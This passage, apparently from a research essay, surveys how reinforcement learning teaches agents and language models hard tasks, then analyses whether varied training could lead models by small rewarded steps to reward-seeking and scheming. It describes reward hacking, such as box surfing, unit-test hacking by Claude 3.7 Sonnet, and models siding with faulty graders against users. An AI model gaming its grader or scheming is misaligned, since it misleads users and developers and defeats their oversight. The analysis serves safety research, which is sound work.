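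Box surfing is a borderline case of reward hacking, since the seekers exploited a flaw but still found the hiders. It built on the unobjectionable skill of climbing ramps, without which the seekers would have had little chance of discovering that they could ride a box.

The number of strategies that emerged also depended on how varied the environment was. With random team sizes, boxes, starting positions and walls, all six strategies appeared. They still appeared when each team had one member and the number and shapes of the boxes were fixed. Without walls, only four strategies appeared even when everything else varied fully, and only two appeared with single-member teams. However, agents also use walls to build forts, so removing the walls does more than reduce variety. In a simpler environment with fixed interior walls, where only the doors and some starting positions varied, agents still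 went through four similar stages.

### When variety helps

Unplanned variety can reliably produce difficult skills without reliably producing any particular one. Suppose a trainer starts with a seven-choice lock and adds a few random choices each time the agent masters it. The agent will eventually open a twenty-choice lock, but the chance that it is a specific one is 1 in 1,048,576. POET's successes are partly like this, because it chose its own courses.

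Lenski and colleagues, by contrast, chose EQU in advance, and almost half of their populations evolved it when all the simpler functions earned rewards. A great many programs perform EQU, whereas a lock has only one correct combination. Those programs also share parts with programs for simpler functions. Variety is therefore more likely to produce a given behavior if the behavior can take many forms and its parts are useful elsewhere.

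Those parts must also earn reward at small enough intervals. In one variant of hide-and-seek, hiders could earn extra points by eating food while hidden. The food moved within a central square, so they needed a fort large enough to enclose the whole square. When the square's sides were one sixth as long as the play area's, hiders learned to build such a fort after about 15 billion samples of experience. At one fifth, this took about 45 billion. At one quarter, they built only a small fort and ignored the food.

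A skill also has to last until it is useful for another task. Baker and colleagues tested how well agents from each stage of hide-and-seek remembered how many boxes had disappeared behind each side of a wall. Agents from the first stage did extremely well, but agents from later stages had lost the ability. POET reduces this risk by giving each course its own agent and keeping up to 20 courses active, so a skill learned on one course remains available while other agents learn something else. In the model with changing goals, frequent switching keeps the shared parts in use. If one goal becomes permanent, the system gradually loses its modular structure.

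Even a skill that the agent still has may not transfer. Hide-and-seek training gave agents a slight advantage on three of five other tasks, but not on building a shelter around an object. Agents that had practiced building forts learned this task more slowly than agents that started from scratch, and ended up no better at it. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled with the original game to reuse in a new setting.

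## How language models are trained on tasks they cannot yet solve

By the time a language model starts reinforcement learning, it has learned to predict a large amount of text and can solve many tasks at least some of the time. Reinforcement learning makes those successes more frequent. For tasks the model never solves, trainers need some version of the methods that work for robots and games, such as curricula, reward shaping and demonstrations.

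### Scoring attempts against each other

Much of this training is group-relative. The best-known algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), handles each task in four steps:

1. The model attempts the same task several times, often eight or more.
2. A grader scores each attempt, typically 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else.
3. The program subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score. The difference is the attempt's advantage.
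4. Training makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and the tokens in attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

If one attempt in eight succeeds, the average score is 1/8, so the success has an advantage of 7/8 and each failure has an advantage of −1/8. Many versions also divide by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which raises the 7/8 to about 2.6 and so gives a rare success more weight. If all eight attempts fail or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

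The number of attempts therefore determines how rare a success can be before training misses it. The table gives the chance that a group contains at least one success.

| Pass rate | 8 attempts | 64 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% | 12.0% |
| 2% | 14.9% | 72.6% | 92.5% |
| 30% | 94.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A practitioners' account, *What Broke & Why* (2026), describes a run in which the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. The task was so far beyond the model that every attempt in every group failed, even though the program had no bug. Such tasks are common. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave a standard collection of math problems to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters. With 32 attempts at each problem, it solved fewer than half of them. Many training programs discard problems that the model never solves.

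When a model starts to solve a hard problem, the change is often abrupt. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, looked for early signs of this change by training a model with 7 billion parameters on the same 1,024 math problems for ten steps. They compared failed attempts on problems the model soon solved with failed attempts on problems it didn't. Both kinds scored zero, but in the first kind the model had been less certain of its next token near the beginning. When every attempt in a group fails, their method, NAPO, gives a larger penalty to failures with more early uncertainty, on the theory that the model still has alternatives there. The share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose by 10.0 points on the 2024 AIME, a difficult high-school math competition, and by 6.6 points on the 2025 one. NAPO gets a gradient from groups with no success,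 but that gradient only pushes the model away from some failures and contains no information about what a correct solution looks like.

### Pretraining as the first bridge

A model that picked each token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would write any particular sequence of 14 tokens about once in 10^70 attempts, so reinforcement learning would have practically no successes to reinforce. Pretraining on text mostly solves this problem by making a vast range of sensible behavior likely enough to sample.

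In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) show how much depends on this starting probability. They rewarded models for producing a 14-word line from the film *Forrest Gump*, with no credit for coming close.

| Model | Before training | After training with sparse reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
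| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The largest model did worst, because it never produced the line. Clay and colleagues then trained it on film quotes, a fifth of which were the target line. After this it produced the line 42.8% of the time, and reinforcement learning raised this to 100%. They also trained all four models to avoid the line, and none of them produced it again, even after reinforcement learning with sparse reward.

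Pretraining thus plays the same role for a language model as imitating gameplay videos did for the Minecraft agent. Pretraining data also covers far more behavior than any set of demonstrations a trainer would put together, including behavior nobody meant to teach.

### A task with no reward at all

Some tasks are still too hard for models to solve. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, built one such task to test methods that researchers had proposed for these cases. The model receives a list of connections that describes a star-shaped graph, with ten branches of ten nodes each, and has to write out the path from the center to the end of one branch. Their model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never solved it.

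Four training methods failed completely:

- **Plain group-relative training** had no successes to reinforce, as expected.
- **VinePPO** scores each step of a solution. It has the model complete the solution several times from before and after the step, and compares how often the completions succeed. No completion ever succeeded, so every step scored zero.
- **Progress rewards** work in a similar way, but a second model, called the prover, writes the completions. With the standard prover, again none succeeded.
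- **Best-of-N training** encourages variety by aiming for at least one correct answer among several. When nearly every attempt fails, it pushes extremely hard against the failures, and the model ended up repeating the same characters.

Prakash and Buvanesh retried the progress-reward method with provers that could already solve 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. These provers gave informative scores for at least half of the steps. The model still learned nothing useful and often filled its answers with repetition, perhaps because steps that helped a capable prover didn't help a model that couldn't solve the graphs. With all four methods, the model did learn a small version of the task with three branches, where it began with a success rate of about 20%, so faulty code is unlikely to explain the failures on the hard graphs.

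What worked was adding easier graphs to the training data and leaving the plain algorithm unchanged. But only some easier graphs helped.

| Graphs mixed with the hard ones | Did the model learn the hard graphs? |
|---|---|
| 5 branches of 5 nodes | Yes |
| 2 branches of 5 nodes | No |
| 5 branches of 2 nodes | No |
| All three kinds | Yes |

On graphs with two branches, the model learned to check both and then commit to an answer, which fails when there are ten. On graphs with branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer in the list and never needed to backtrack. Graphs with five branches of five nodes required it to follow a branch to the end, return and try the next one, and the same procedure solves the hard graphs. One of the provers, trained only on these five-by-five graphs, already solved about 65% of the hard ones.

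An easier task may teach nothing that carries over, as with the altered fourteen-choice lock. But the unhelpful graphs did no lasting damage when the mixture also contained helpful ones, so a trainer who can't tell them apart can include them all. The study tested one small model on one artificial task. A larger model would find these graphs easier, but Prakash and Buvanesh expect it to hit the same barrier on harder ones.

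### Giving away the beginning of a solution

Real math problems seldom come with a series of easier versions, but many come with a written solution. In a method called privileged on-policy exploration (POPE), Qu and colleagues give the model the beginning of that solution. For each problem, they try openings of different lengths and keep the shortest one from which the model finishes correctly at least once. If none works, they use a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution. The model then trains on an equal mixture of problems with and without the opening, with an instruction to build on any opening it receives. It trains only on its own continuations, never on the human text.

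They tested POPE on 256 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. The table gives success rates on these problems after different kinds of training.

| Training data | One attempt | At least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| Hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| Hard problems, with guidance | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| Hard and 256 easy problems | 8.2% | 23.8% |
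| Hard and 256 easy problems, with guidance | 14.3% | 38.9% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy problems | 2.2% | 25.1% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy problems, with guidance | 14.0% | 36.4% |

The untrained model solved a few of the problems in this new round of attempts, so they were extremely hard for it but not impossible. This is why ordinary training on them made progress. Guidance helped further, and it helped most when the mixture also contained many easy problems.

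The model trained on these problems, so some of the gain could come from remembering answers. Results on separate competition problems suggest it also learned something more general. With 1,000 easy problems in the mixture, guidance raised single-attempt accuracy on HMMT 2025, a hard student competition, from 37.0% to 40.5%, and success within 16 attempts from 60.1% to 70.4%. Guidance made almost no difference on the easier AIME 2025.

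The reverse curricula for robots moved the starting point back little by little, whereas POPE keeps one fixed opening per problem, so it isn't obvious why practice with the opening should help when the opening is missing. Qu and colleagues think it helps because of how these models reason. The models restate earlier steps, check them and sometimes start over, so when they continue from an opening, they also practice reasoning they could reach by themselves. To test this, Qu and colleagues told the model not to repeat or refer to any part of the opening. It then solved more problems with the opening and fewer without it, as their explanation predicts.

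Imitating the human solutions worked much worse. A model trained on the full solutions succeeded in only 2.0% of single attempts on the hard problems, and it did worse on AIME and HMMT than before training. Qu and colleagues attribute this to the difference between how people write up a proof and how the model reasons.

Easy problems did harm here, although they helped on star graphs. Qu and colleagues attribute the harm to what they call ray interference, in which training concentrates on problems that already earn reward, and the resulting changes to the model hold back progress on the others. In a smaller experiment with one hard and one easy problem, an unrelated easy problem slowed learning on the hard one considerably, while a closely related one did much less harm. The easy and hard star graphs were very closely related, since one procedure solves both. The model also had no progress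 on the hard graphs to lose. Easy tasks therefore help when they exercise the skill the model is missing, and otherwise they can interfere with learning it.

Another way to get a related easy problem is to rewrite the hard one. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) took problems that a model had failed 64 times and rewrote them in easier formats. The model solved more of them, and after it trained on its own successful answers, it also did better on the original problems.

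### Rewarding the steps of a solution

Trainers can also keep the hard task and reward partial progress. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, while an outcome reward model scores only the result. According to the survey by Yang and colleagues, people labeled every step by hand for the first large process reward models. Later models estimate a step's value from how often completions from that point succeed, which costs less but often gives worse labels. This method also fails where VinePPO did, because the estimates can't distinguish good steps from bad ones when no completion succeeds.

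Clay and colleagues avoided that weakness by designing the rewards for a single AIME problem. The task is to count the pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 that satisfy an equation, and the answer is 117. A larger model read each attempt and awarded points for five milestones, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. The correct answer earned 1. An answer of 118, which comes from counting one pair twice, earned 0.6.

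Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct initially solved the problem in 3.9% of attempts. Training with sparse reward raised this to 10.2%, and training with the milestones raised it to 92.2%. Because the model keeps the points for each milestone, the milestones can provide a learning signal where a potential function could not. Keeping the points also lets the model exploit the milestones, so the design includes several precautions. Later milestones are worth more, to encourage the model to continue past the first few. The model loses 0.3 for repeating steps to collect credit again, and 0.5 for not giving a final answer in the required format.

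Clay and colleagues conclude that dense rewards can teach behavior that has almost no support in the original model. Their results support this for rare behavior but not for absent behavior. On the film quote, a reward for similar spelling took Qwen3-1.7B from 0.5% to 48.8%, compared with 10.0% under sparse reward. Qwen3-8B started at zero and stayed there. A version of the math model that they had trained to avoid the correct answer also stayed at zero, although its average reward climbed to about 0.6. The scheme gives 0.6 for reaching all five milestones or for answering 118, so the model had probably learned to collect the partial credit without giving the correct answer.

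The math experiment also trained and tested the model on the same problem, with milestones written for that problem alone. It clearly shows that good partial credit can help a model get through a low-reward region, but it didn't test whether anyone can supply such credit for thousands of different tasks.

### New abilities or more frequent ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more frequent, the base model should catch up once both get enough attempts.

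Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found this pattern with a 4-billion-parameter model on 120 AIME problems. Training raised the model's success rate on a single attempt from 10.3% to 19.8%. With 128 attempts per problem, the trained model's lead shrank to 4.6 percentage points. With 256, the trained model solved 61.4% of the problems and the untrained one solved 61.6%.

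They also traced the gain to a small number of choices. They had the untrained model write the solutions, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next tokens. This affected about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain on single attempts. Making the untrained model begin with "Alright" recovered 35%. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule, to imitate how the trained model stops to check its work, made the results much worse, so the trained model had learned something about when to check.

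This evidence has limits. The two models combined solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, more than the trained model solved alone, so the trained model's choices can be useful on problems where its own, less varied attempts fail. Zhang and colleagues also caution that no finite number of attempts reveals everything a model could produce. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing would hit the right one in 256 attempts about 23% of the time. Some of the successes within 256 attempts may therefore be lucky guesses, which are more likely for the model with more varied answers.

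Other results also suggest that training mostly strengthens tendencies the model already has. Clay and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that random rewards can improve a Qwen model's math scores if the model trains only on math problems. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the improvement must come from making the model's most likely answers even more likely. The same training lowered OLMo 3's score on a set of grade-school problems from 86% to about 32%. In *LLMZero* (2026), nine chemistry tasks stayed at 0% under every training method because the model couldn't write valid descriptions of molecules. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, improving significantly on the original model may take exponentially many graded attempts if the grader checks only the outcome.

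The best evidence that training can produce new abilities comes from training that includes a way past sparse reward. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used families of programming problems that the original models failed even with many attempts. After a long period with almost no reward, some models suddenly climbed to nearly perfect accuracy. Prakash and Buvanesh describe the strategy as similar to their own.

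Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, combined a curriculum with demonstrations. In each of three rounds, they measured how many attempts a model needed for each problem and picked 20 problems near the limit of what it could solve in 256 attempts. The model imitated a teacher's worked solutions to these and then had ordinary group-relative training. Across five models, the average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5. The missing ideas may have come from the teacher, so the result doesn't show what reinforcement learning can discover unaided. It does show that imitation doesn't have to be harmful. Cai and colleagues used only a few solutions and asked the teacher for explicit reflection and checking, which is closer to how such models reason than a human proof is.

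Much of the remaining dispute concerns composition, the ability to combine known skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had learned two math skills separately usually failed at problems that required both. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on chains of three to five small problems, where each answer feeds into the next. If the models had first seen worked examples of two-part chains, reinforcement learning extended the skill to longer ones. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the models could solve each part. The paper notes that earlier work, by contrast, found that reinforcement learning can teach composition to a model that has only the separate skills.

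Practice on combined tasks helps more consistently. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems and tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model solved 69.4% of these, compared with 40.3% after training on single problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but that training only on those skills may not be enough for the combined tasks.

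Much of this disagreement comes from differences in what the model already knew and what the training tasks contained. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) controlled both by using artificial reasoning problems. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only if pretraining had left room for improvement and the tasks were difficult but within reach. Sparse reward by itself seems mainly to make existing solutions more frequent, and the range of solvable problems grows when the training data supply the intermediate steps. These experiments used models far smaller than frontier models, so they are better evidence for this pattern than for the limits of the largest models. An increase in frequency can also matter as much as a new ability, because a behavior that goes from one attempt in 200 to half of all attempts, as the film quote did, changes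 what the model does in practice.

### What frontier developers train on

Frontier developers publish little about their training tasks. For an early 2026 article from the research organization Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at frontier laboratories, newer AI companies and startups that build training environments. A training environment is the setting the model works in, such as a code repository or a copy of a website, and it may support one task or hundreds.

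Several interviewees wanted tasks that the model solves at least about 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. These two standards roughly agree, since at a 2% pass rate, a group of 64 attempts contains a success about 73% of the time. A pass rate of zero may also mean that the task is impossible. One founder would accept such a task only if a second person had solved it without seeing the answer.

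A developer might also retire a task as too easy once the model passes it about 70% of the time. The model can still learn from such a task, since 94% of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one failure, but the computing time may be better used on a harder task. Tasks typically cost between $200 and $2,000 to make, and Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computation for each task during training.

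Developers also care about how the tasks fit together. One researcher called for a "smooth gradient" of difficulty, and another interviewee suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%. After some training on the easier tasks, the model begins to solve those that started at zero. A researcher also said that tasks should be compositional, meaning similar to each other and reliant on common skills. These are individual opinions, and Barber and Denain's interviews can't establish how widely laboratories follow them. But the conditions they describe are much like those under which simulated programs evolved EQU, where simpler functions earned their own rewards and shared parts with the complex one. Developers set up these conditions to teach skills they want, but the same conditions could also teach skills they don't want.

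Training tasks are becoming more varied. Mathematics and programming came first because their answers are easy to check. By early 2026, demand was growing for office tasks such as filing expense reports, building spreadsheets and updating customer records, often in copies of commercial software. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product like Slack. Interviewees also expected longer tasks that run across several programs. Their most consistent demand was for environments that are hard to exploit through reward hacking. Developers also collect successful attempts from the environments and train later models to imitate them.

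According to Barber and Denain, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model as a programming agent in about 120,000 environments, where it read and edited files, ran commands and earned reward when its code passed automated tests. Many of the tasks came from real problems that users had reported on the code-sharing site GitHub. Other environments covered command-line work, web development and general tool use. As this training continued, the model also improved at other kinds of tasks besides programming.

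## Whether training gaming could be reached by small rewarded steps

Training on thousands of varied tasks rewards skills that no developer listed in advance. Training gaming could be one of them if a model can learn it in steps that each earn reward. Researchers have debated this mostly for scheming, where such steps are hardest to find.

### The nearest goal that earns full reward

Carlsmith, in *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, a chapter of *Scheming AIs*, examines how training might turn a model into a schemer. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of making small changes to a model's parameters. Carlsmith calls a goal "max-reward" if pursuing it during training earns about as much reward as the model's abilities allow. His "nearest max-reward goal" story then runs as follows:

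1. By the time a model understands that it is in training, it has a goal that earns less than the maximum reward.
2. By then it also knows enough about the world to game its training, if it had a reason to.
3. The easiest way for gradient descent to raise the reward to the maximum is to give the model a goal that makes it scheme.
4. Gradient descent therefore turns it into a schemer.

Carlsmith accepts the second premise as true almost by definition. Developers could try to make the first premise false by shaping the model's goals early, but they would have to bring those goals so close to a harmless max-reward goal that no scheming goal is closer.

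The third premise needs the most support, because other changes would also bring full reward. The model could come to want exactly what its developers specified, reward for its own sake, or something else that happens to coincide with reward in training. A model that understands its situation has the concepts for all of these goals.

Small training steps might reach a scheming goal because there are so many such goals. "Maximize x over all of space and time" could motivate scheming for many different values of x, so one such goal is probably close to the model's current goals. Carlsmith compares this to a man with ten Mexican and a hundred Chinese restaurants within ten miles of his house. The nearest restaurant is probably Chinese, unless the Chinese restaurants are all in the same distant neighborhood. Scheming goals may be clustered like this, because a model whose goals cover only the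 current episode would need a longer time horizon to have any of them.

Harmless goals also have an advantage because training has already pushed the model toward things that earn reward. If developers reward a model for collecting gold coins and it has learned to collect round gold objects, a small correction is enough to make it pursue coins instead. The model's motives may also be a mix of habits and impulses, with no single goal that training could replace. Redirecting all of them toward the distant future would then take many more changes than directing them more accurately at what earns reward within the episode.

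### Gradient descent cannot jump

Carlsmith's main objection to the story is that gradient descent takes tiny steps and follows only the improvements in reward they bring. So a goal can be close to the current one and still be out of reach, just as a lock gives no reward while one choice is still wrong.

He illustrates this with an example from Hubinger (2022), in which a model that wants gold coins in the current episode comes to want them over all time. The new goal gives it a reason to perform well in training, so that it survives unchanged and can collect more coins later. Dropping the time limit is a single, simple change when described in words, but extending it gradually may not raise the reward. If an episode lasts an hour and the model sees no chance of escaping further training for a year, a horizon of two hours or a week still gives it no reason to scheme.

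Reward may even fall on the way from a short-term goal to scheming. Carlsmith imagines a model that has five minutes to solve a math problem and cares whether anyone ever solves it. The model might spend the five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within a century, and training would penalize it. The intermediate steps therefore seem to leave reward unchanged or lower it.

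Carlsmith also compares the model to a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family. No tiny change in the strength of his synapses would make him devoted to the far future. A model might need new machinery for reasoning as well as a new goal, because a schemer has to reason from its distant aim back to the task in front of it.

Carlsmith considers this a relatively strong objection. If gradient descent can't detect the benefits of scheming, training won't produce a schemer by this route. But he doesn't think we can count on that, because a large network has an enormous number of parameters, and intuitions about what small improvements can't achieve have been wrong before, as when people doubted that eyes could evolve. Counting every route to scheming, he estimates a probability of about 25% that standard training of a somewhat better than human, goal-directed and situationally aware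 model would produce a schemer.

The eye is a helpful comparison because its early stages were useful by themselves. An animal with a patch of light-sensitive cells can tell day from night. To make the same case for scheming, one would have to identify early stages that already earn reward.

### Thoughts that never occur

A stage can earn reward only if the model sometimes reaches it. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning agents will probably not come to care mainly about reward, because reward strengthens only the computations that led to it. Suppose an AI is rewarded for putting trash in a can. While doing this, it is presumably processing information about trash and cans, so training strengthens its ability to recognize and grab trash. If it later learns that pressing a button produces reward, it has no motive to press the button, because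 training has never reinforced thoughts about getting reward.

If an agent thought "this will lead to reward" just before a successful action, it would become more likely to think so again. Turner accepts that this could make an agent care about reward, but asks why an early agent would have the thought at all. An agent putting away trash in a blue room could just as easily think that putting away trash leads to blue walls.

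The exploration problem from the twenty-choice lock also applies to thoughts. If a model thinks about its grader in only one attempt out of a million, reward can barely strengthen that tendency, however useful it would be.

Turner's essay contains two exceptions. First, with a broad curriculum, many different tasks might reinforce thoughts about reward, while each task-specific habit is reinforced only in its own setting. Second, starting from a pretrained language model changes which thoughts are available, though the essay doesn't analyze this case. Both exceptions apply to current language models. Their pretraining text includes exam advice, discussions of hidden test cases and papers about reward hacking, so they can produce thoughts about graders from the start.

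In a review posted below the essay, Olli Järviniemi agrees with its basic point that an agent doesn't seek reward simply because it was trained with reward. Järviniemi later added that this point is fully compatible with some models seeking reward, called that "very likely" to happen in various forms, and cited Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hacking of unit tests as an example. The example is weaker evidence of reward seeking than it looks, since a model can hack rewards without having a concept of reward.

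For a pretrained model, then, the main uncertainty is whether thoughts about its grader earn more reward than thoughts about the task, rather than whether such thoughts occur at all.

### A ladder of ordinary tasks

The strongest case that varied training could lead to training gaming without anyone planning it is a series of small steps, each of which some ordinary training task would reward even if the later steps never followed.

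| Step | A task that would reward it |
|---|---|
| 1. Infer unstated requirements | Writing a sorting function that also has to handle an empty list |
| 2. Predict hidden tests | Following a vague specification with two sensible readings, when the tests accept only one |
| 3. Infer the grader's criteria | Writing an essay that another model scores by a rubric the writer can't see |
| 4. Favor the grader over the user when they conflict | Writing code for a faulty test that only a wrong answer passes |
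| 5. Seek reward generally | Working in an unfamiliar environment with unclear instructions |
| 6. Seek reward for a goal beyond the episode | None that rewards this more than step 5 |

Users want the model to take the first step, which is to infer requirements they left unstated. For example, someone who asks for a sorting function expects it to work on an empty list. In the second step, the model uses the same skill to predict what a test will check. This usually matches what the user would want, but when the two differ, following the prediction about the test earns the reward. If two readings of a specification seem equally sensible but test writers choose the stricter one 80% of the time, a model that has learned this can pass 80% of such tasks instead of the 50% it would pass by guessing.

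The third step extends this to graders that judge style or quality. A student who studies old exams to learn what the examiner likes does much the same, and people wouldn't normally call that scheming. But the model now has some idea of a grader that is separate from its idea of the user.

The fourth step earns extra reward only if the grader is wrong. That may be rare, but rarity gives only limited protection against the model learning this step. Suppose 2% of coding tasks have a faulty test. A model that always does what the user wants then loses at most two percentage points of average reward. But in group-relative training, if only one attempt in a group passes a faulty test by guessing the output it accepts, that attempt is reinforced as strongly as the only correct answer in a group on a sound task. The earlier steps make such a guess more likely, so they help the model get its first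 successes on the fourth.

A model can also learn to pass faulty tests without going through this sequence of steps. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026) distinguishes cheating on the task described in the model's instructions from exploiting a badly specified reward during training. Exploiting the reward requires only that training reinforce a high-scoring behavior, such as skipping difficult tests, so cheating alone is weak evidence for the fourth step. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, reporting that successive checkpoints of o3 increasingly sided with the grader against users and developers.

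No single task rewards the fifth step for being general, because on any one task a narrow habit can earn as much reward as a general interest in reward. Only the variety of tasks could favor the general interest.

### What varied tasks have in common

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Cotra considers a model that learns from human feedback on many kinds of challenging tasks, including software development, novel-writing and games. A habit that helps with novels may be useless in software, but an interest in grades could be useful in every task, because every task ends with a grade.

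Mallen (2026), in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, develops this idea with what Mallen calls the behavioral selection model. To predict a model's motives, one asks what behavior each motive would cause, and how far that behavior would lead training and deployment to preserve the motive. Three kinds of motive do well by this standard:

- **Fitness-seeking** motives aim at being selected, or at something that leads closely to it. Reward-seeking is the best-known example. Others are seeking a high return for each single action, and seeking to remain the model that developers use.
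- **Scheming** motives aim at something that being selected makes possible, such as long-term power.
- **Kludges** are collections of narrower motives that together produce well-rewarded behavior.

Fitness-seeking and scheming have an advantage because a single goal covers every situation, so training can reinforce it everywhere. A rough calculation shows how this could make up for the goal being rare at first. Suppose a model thinks about grading in 0.1% of its attempts in every environment, and in each environment it also has a local habit, which it uses in 5% of its attempts there. If both raise reward equally, each environment reinforces its local habit 50 times as much as it reinforces thinking about grading. But every environment reinforces thinking about grading. If that reinforcement transfers fully between environments, thinking about grading is reinforced as much as each local habit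 once there are 50 environments. If only a fifth of it transfers, this takes about 250.

*Physics of RL* (2026) studies a more detailed version of this race. Its toy model sorts attempts into those that reason about reward and those that don't. Each kind has its own skill level, which improves with practice, and both the skills and the tendency to reason about reward can transfer between environments. In a single environment, attempts that reason about reward can win out if they start more skilled or improve fast enough to catch up. With more environments, they can win from a much lower starting probability. The number of environments needed rises as that probability falls, roughly as a power law. The result also held in simulations where environments differed in difficulty and similarity, as long as reasoning about reward gave an advantage in skill on average and transferred at least as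 well as the skills used without it.

The argument depends mostly on those two conditions. One commenter on the essay objects that reasoning about reward has a downside, and that if it only relies on the ordinary skill for each task, training should improve that skill instead. The model also assumes that getting better at a task directly doesn't help an attempt that reasons about reward. Relaxing this assumption would make reward-seeking easier to reach. The essay presents the effect of variety as a hypothesis and proposes testing it on language models in which researchers can measure the advantage and the transfer.

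### Instructions are shared too

Nearly every task in a varied set comes with a request as well as a grader, so training also reinforces a general motive to do what is asked. After pretraining and practice at following instructions, this motive is probably far more common than thoughts about reward. Variety can therefore explain why training would favor a general motive over narrow habits, but not why that motive would be reward-seeking. Reward distinguishes a motive to do what is asked from a motive to seek reward only when doing the task as intended and satisfying the grader require different actions, as when a test is faulty.

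How much a head start helps depends on the size of that gap. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) compares an honest approach that succeeds on 80% of tasks with a hacking approach that always succeeds. While most attempts still fail, the honest approach extends its lead if it is more than 1.25 times as common, because how strongly training reinforces an approach depends on its frequency as well as its reward. Once nearly all attempts are honest, the average reward settles near 0.8 and the hacking approach begins to catch up. Hacking always overtakes honesty given unlimited training on the exact gradient, but if it starts out very rare, a real training run may end first. Training on small groups of attempts makes the outcome less predictable, since a few lucky early hacks can decide it.

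Narrow habits may also be good enough to earn reward. Even a thousand environments might use only a handful of grading methods, and the model could learn one habit for each. Habits also take little thought, which helps if training penalizes long answers. In unfamiliar environments, though, a model that can work out what earns reward does better than one that relies on habits. Training therefore favors reward-seeking more when developers keep adding new kinds of graders than when they add new tasks with familiar ones.

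Developers can also train explicitly for honesty. In Geodesic's model, making the honest approach more common before reinforcement learning begins gives it a longer lead. Rewarding honesty does less once a model already seeks reward, because such a model will be honest to pass any honesty test it recognizes. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misbehavior may change what a reward-seeking model believes its grader rewards without changing its motives. Honesty training does penalize a reward-seeker that misjudges the grader, but the penalty also teaches it to judge the grader better.

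Mallen considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise. The argument from variety makes the fifth step plausible, particularly when graders are both diverse and flawed, but it doesn't show that the step would happen by default.

### From seeking reward to scheming

The sixth step is different because it changes why the model wants reward but not how it behaves in training. A model that wants reward for its own sake and one that wants it as a means to later power can give the same answers and earn the same reward. When they do, the policy gradient doesn't push the model from one motive toward the other.

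The order in which a model acquires its motives therefore makes a large difference. The following table uses invented rewards for four models.

| | Pursues its goal directly | Aims at reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal beyond the episode | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| A goal beyond the episode | 0.75 | 0.95 |

The model at the lower left scores lowest because it sometimes gives up immediate reward for its long-term goal. Aiming at reward instead would raise its score by 0.20, so training favors scheming in a model that already has a suitable long-term goal. But moving from the upper row to the lower one lowers the score by 0.05 on the left and doesn't change it on the right. A series of rewarded steps through reward-seeking therefore stops one step short of scheming, and something other than reward has to produce that last step.

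When two motives earn equal reward, chance might move a model from one to the other, but training can also make the rarer motive relatively rarer. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) analyze a model that mixes several fixed policies and learns only how often to use each. They prove that when two policies both earn the highest reward, and at least one other earns less, whichever of the two is more common at the start increases its lead. Suppose a model seeks reward for its own sake in 1% of attempts and schemes in 0.1%, that both always succeed, and that all other attempts fail. Under the exact gradient, the ratio of reward-seeking to scheming grows from 10 to 1 at the start to about 86 to 1 when half of all attempts succeed, and about 850 to 1 when 99% do.

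Real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of attempts, so chance also affects the outcome. In Geodesic's simulations with small groups and large updates, runs that began with two equally common and equally rewarded actions often ended up strongly favoring one. Chance could therefore select scheming if it were already about as common as reward-seeking, but probably not if scheming were rare. The effect also fades once nearly all attempts succeed and group-relative training stalls. All these results depend on how the toy models represent a policy, and Geodesic lists other representations as an open problem.

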